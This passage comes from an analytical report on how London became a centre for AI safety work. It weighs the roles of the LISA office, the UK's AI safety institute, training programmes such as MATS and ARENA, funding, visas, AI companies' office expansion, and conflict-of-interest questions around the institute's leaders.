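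There is also no evidence that people from LISA's programmes dominate the institute. The Star reports that the institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the institute also lists nonprofits, start-ups and the prime minister's office. In 2023, the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, at the same time as Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work. This range of backgrounds is a reasonable but incomplete reply to the charge that the institute hires from one small circle, because people with different employers can still hold the same views. The Citizens, for example, placed both Krueger, an academic, and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, in the effective altruism movement.

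The government narrowed its view of AI risk in February 2025, when ministers ended the institute's work on bias. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025). Effective altruists may have welcomed a focus on severe risks, but there is no evidence that they asked for it.

### Hogarth's investments and the influence of companies

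Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. The terms are set out in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from DSIT, the institute's former parent department. He also gave up his holdings in two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, which the department considered outside the Taskforce's scope even though Faculty was a Taskforce partner. The sale price was set at the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not profit from later events. He kept a stake in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from it, and agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in.

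Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares was costly, as the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. He told the New York Times that, with a mortgage to pay, "it wasn't a trivial decision at all". The sale is strong evidence that he took financial conflicts seriously, but it does not address the concern about a shared outlook, since he could still hold the same opinions afterwards. It also covers only one person. The Citizens had asked how the department would handle the interests of everyone else on the Taskforce, and got no answer.

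Companies' influence on the institute is better documented than LISA's. In 2023, the government asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TIME reports that the companies refused and the government gave way, partly because officials wanted to keep the companies cooperative. Instead, the companies let the institute test the models through a chat interface and agreed not to keep logs of its tests.

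In September 2026, Clifford, who had helped set up the Taskforce, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder that buys Anthropic's services, and a government department had approved the arrangement. Within days, he announced that he would resign from ARIA, after the chair of a parliamentary committee called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has accused him of anything improper. The committee's chair still wants to see the assessments that led the department to approve the arrangement.

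## How far LISA and the institute explain London's growth in AI safety

A city is likely to become a centre for AI safety if it has employers, training for newcomers, funding, somewhere for researchers to meet, and access to government. London has all of these, but some predate LISA and the institute.

Google DeepMind began in London and became part of Google in 2014. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* puts DeepMind's UK staff at around 2,000, though only some of them work on safety. Newcomers seeking training can apply to GovAI, an AI policy think tank, as well as to the programmes LISA hosts. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes two fellowships a year in its London office, each with 40 to 50 people. Together they take 80 to 100 people a year, about as many as finished the last three rounds of ARENA.

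Funding is probably London's weakest point. Open Philanthropy, LISA's best-documented funder, is based in San Francisco. The institute's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million, funds researchers worldwide, so much of the money goes outside London.

Access to government is London's clearest advantage over Berkeley. Fox and colleagues wrote that London's policymakers and researchers are all within 30 minutes of each other, whereas Berkeley is a five-hour flight from Washington. They also claimed that no other office in London was only for people working on AI safety.

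### LISA's case for London

LISA's founders argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. It also had many researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. The government had shown its concern about AI safety by holding the Bletchley Park summit and founding the institute. They also thought British immigration rules were easier than American ones, and that good transport links made London a convenient base for visitors.

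On this account, LISA was a way to use advantages London already had. The founders thought the city lacked investment in shared facilities. LISA opened in September 2023, before the institute existed, so it was not a response to the institute.

There is some evidence that people wanted an alternative to California. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 people onto its extension. About 16 worked at LISA, four at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. But MATS says that most fellows in its main programme, which comes before the extension, have worked from Berkeley. Those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer to be in the UK.

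### Whether visas favour London

The immigration argument is weaker than LISA's founders suggested, because it depends on which organisation someone joins. MATS offers London as a fallback for fellows who have trouble getting an American visa. But it arranges J-1 exchange-visitor visas for people going to Berkeley and offers no visa support for its main programme in London. The fallback is therefore most useful to people who already have permission to be in Britain. Someone without permission to be in either country might have to take part remotely, if the mentor agrees.

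London has one advantage for MATS fellows with other commitments. Fellows who need a J-1 visa to attend in Berkeley must do so full-time, while fellows in the UK can sometimes take part for 20 hours a week.

LASR Labs fits the founders' argument better. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, it promised visa support under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a temporary route for training, research and work experience. This lets a foreign researcher spend 13 weeks at LISA, but staying for a permanent job usually requires an employer to sponsor another visa. The institute sponsors visas for technical posts. When MATS advertised for programme managers in July 2026, it could not sponsor British work visas for its London staff, though it would consider people who lived in the EU and travelled in.

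### Signs of growth at LISA and MATS

LISA's funding has grown quickly. Open Philanthropy recommended $237,000 for general support in November 2023, and the £563,600 grant followed in July 2024. The largest grant, £1,268,000, came in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy. A fourth grant, of £640,000 over two years, was for a London coworking space. Open Philanthropy doesn't give its date but had made it by the end of 2025. No later grant is known.

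The four grants total about $3.4 million, which would fund the institute's work for about two weeks. The March 2025 grant was more than twice the size of the one before, but Open Philanthropy did not specify how long it should last, so LISA's annual budget may not have doubled.

MATS has grown too, and its London office is not inside LISA. Two job adverts from 2026, MATS's *Office Manager (London)* and MATS's *Community Manager (London)*, place the office on Central Street. The Charity Commission lists LISA at 25 Holywell Row. It is unclear when MATS set up on Central Street. An advert from autumn 2025, MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*, gives the location only as Old Street, which is close to both addresses.

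MATS supported 98 fellows in summer 2025 and planned for 120 in summer 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*. Its extension cohorts have roughly doubled since spring 2024, to 70–80 fellows. In September 2026 it began its first autumn cohort, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. These numbers combine Berkeley, London and remote fellows, so they do not show how much of the growth took place in London.

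LISA is also busier. In summer 2026, four of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 complained that the office had become so congested that they struggled to concentrate. Participants mentioned talks next to the main working area, little space around the desks, and delays at a new turnstile. ARENA attributed the congestion to LISA's popularity. Others liked the bustle, and participants rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average. The complaints suggest that demand has outgrown the space, but they are a poor measure of growth because LISA has not published how many people use the office.

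Accommodation in London is also a constraint. ARENA housed participants in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. It noted that summer demand for group accommodation in London raises prices and limits choice.

### The AI companies' expansion

The AI companies are growing on a much larger scale. AI firms took more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026). *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) gives 211,000 square feet for 2025 and 130,000 for 2024.

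Another count shows slower growth. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI's office land grab* cites figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank: 661,068 square feet for the first half of 2026 and 500,000 for all of 2025. The two counts probably define AI firms differently, but in both, the total for the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

Office space is a poor measure of AI safety work. Anthropic's new lease is for about 158,500 square feet and OpenAI's is for about 95,500, together roughly a third of the 2026 total. Many of the other companies expanding in London, such as Databricks and Replit, sell data or coding tools.

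Staff numbers are more useful where companies publish them. Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*. Its new office has space for 800. If Anthropic filled it and kept the same proportion of safety researchers, it would have about 240 in London, more than twice the 100 or so technical staff the institute reports. That proportion could easily fall, though, because Anthropic is also expanding its commercial work.

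OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that the researchers' work will include evaluation and alignment. OpenAI has about 200 staff in London, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that the new office will have room for 544 people. OpenAI has not said how many of those places are for researchers, or how many are for safety researchers.

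The institute may have helped to attract Anthropic. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Pip White, who runs the company's business in the region, praised Britain's "institutions that understand what’s at stake with AI safety". White also mentioned the country's ambitious businesses and AI talent, and UK officials had been courting Anthropic after its tensions with the US government, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. The institute was therefore at most one of several reasons, and companies tend to praise their hosts when they announce an office. Anthropic works closely with the institute on testing its models, but that work alone would not require office space for 800 people.

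The expansion could also make hiring harder for LISA's members and the institute. Constantin reports that the American companies are bidding up pay for the talent that British start-ups need, and nonprofits and government are even less able to match it.

### London and Berkeley

Berkeley is still the larger centre for MATS, the only programme that publishes a comparison of the two cities. Berkeley also provided a model for LISA, whose founders described it as the same kind of organisation as Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared research offices in Berkeley. According to MATS, its two co-founders also helped to found LISA. London's main meeting place for AI safety researchers therefore grew partly out of the Berkeley community.

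The institute wanted a presence near the American companies too. In May 2024 it announced a San Francisco office, which the technology secretary linked to Britain's alliance with the United States on AI safety, as BusinessCloud reported. London lost a senior researcher when Geoffrey Irving returned to the Bay Area, but nobody has published how many others have made the same move. LASR Labs lists the EU's AI Act office and OpenAI's dangerous capabilities team among its alumni's employers, so some of the people it trains probably leave London.

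People also come to London from the United States, at least for training. Harvard FAS Career Services advertised Pivotal's 2026 fellowship at LISA to its students, with a stipend of £6,000–£8,000 and help with travel from the United States. London can be useful to the field without overtaking Berkeley. It can keep people who would otherwise have given up on AI safety because they could not move to California, although nobody knows how many there are.

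### What caused the growth

No public count of AI safety staff by city exists, so London's growth cannot be measured directly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety, and that the number has been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, a city that only kept its share of the field would have grown by about three quarters between 2023 and 2026. That figure is only a rough guide to how much London would have grown without LISA and the institute, because the worldwide total presumably includes the institute's own staff.

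Much of the companies' growth would probably have come without LISA or the institute. The companies already had London offices when LISA's founders made their case, and Google DeepMind had been training researchers there for years. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said it started in London because of the country's "potential and talent", according to the newsletter News Machines. The surge in office leases also includes many firms with no particular interest in safety. Philip Hobley of Knight Frank attributes the surge to AI companies moving into permanent headquarters once they have funding and growing revenue.

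The institute is the largest addition to AI safety in London that clearly depended on a decision by the British government. It created more than 100 technical posts in about three years, though some went to people already in the field, such as Irving, who was working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Without the institute, many of its researchers would probably have found related work at companies or universities, some of them abroad. But they would have had much less contact with ministers and officials, and no company would have given the government its own team of testers.

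LISA's contribution is smaller, and harder to separate from that of the programmes it hosts. Without LISA, ARENA and LASR Labs could have rented rooms elsewhere, as MATS now does, but they would have lost the contact with people from other organisations that ARENA's participants valued highly. Many of these participants said they learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of the 39 answers it counted were about personal connections and 18 were about skills. The survey included no ARENA round held outside LISA for comparison, so these answers don't measure how much the office itself added.

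LISA also depends on the employers around it. Of the eight guest speakers at ARENA 8.0, three worked at Google DeepMind and one at the institute. Without these employers in London, more of the people who train at LISA would have to leave the city to find a job. The institute depends less on LISA, because it recruits from many other places.
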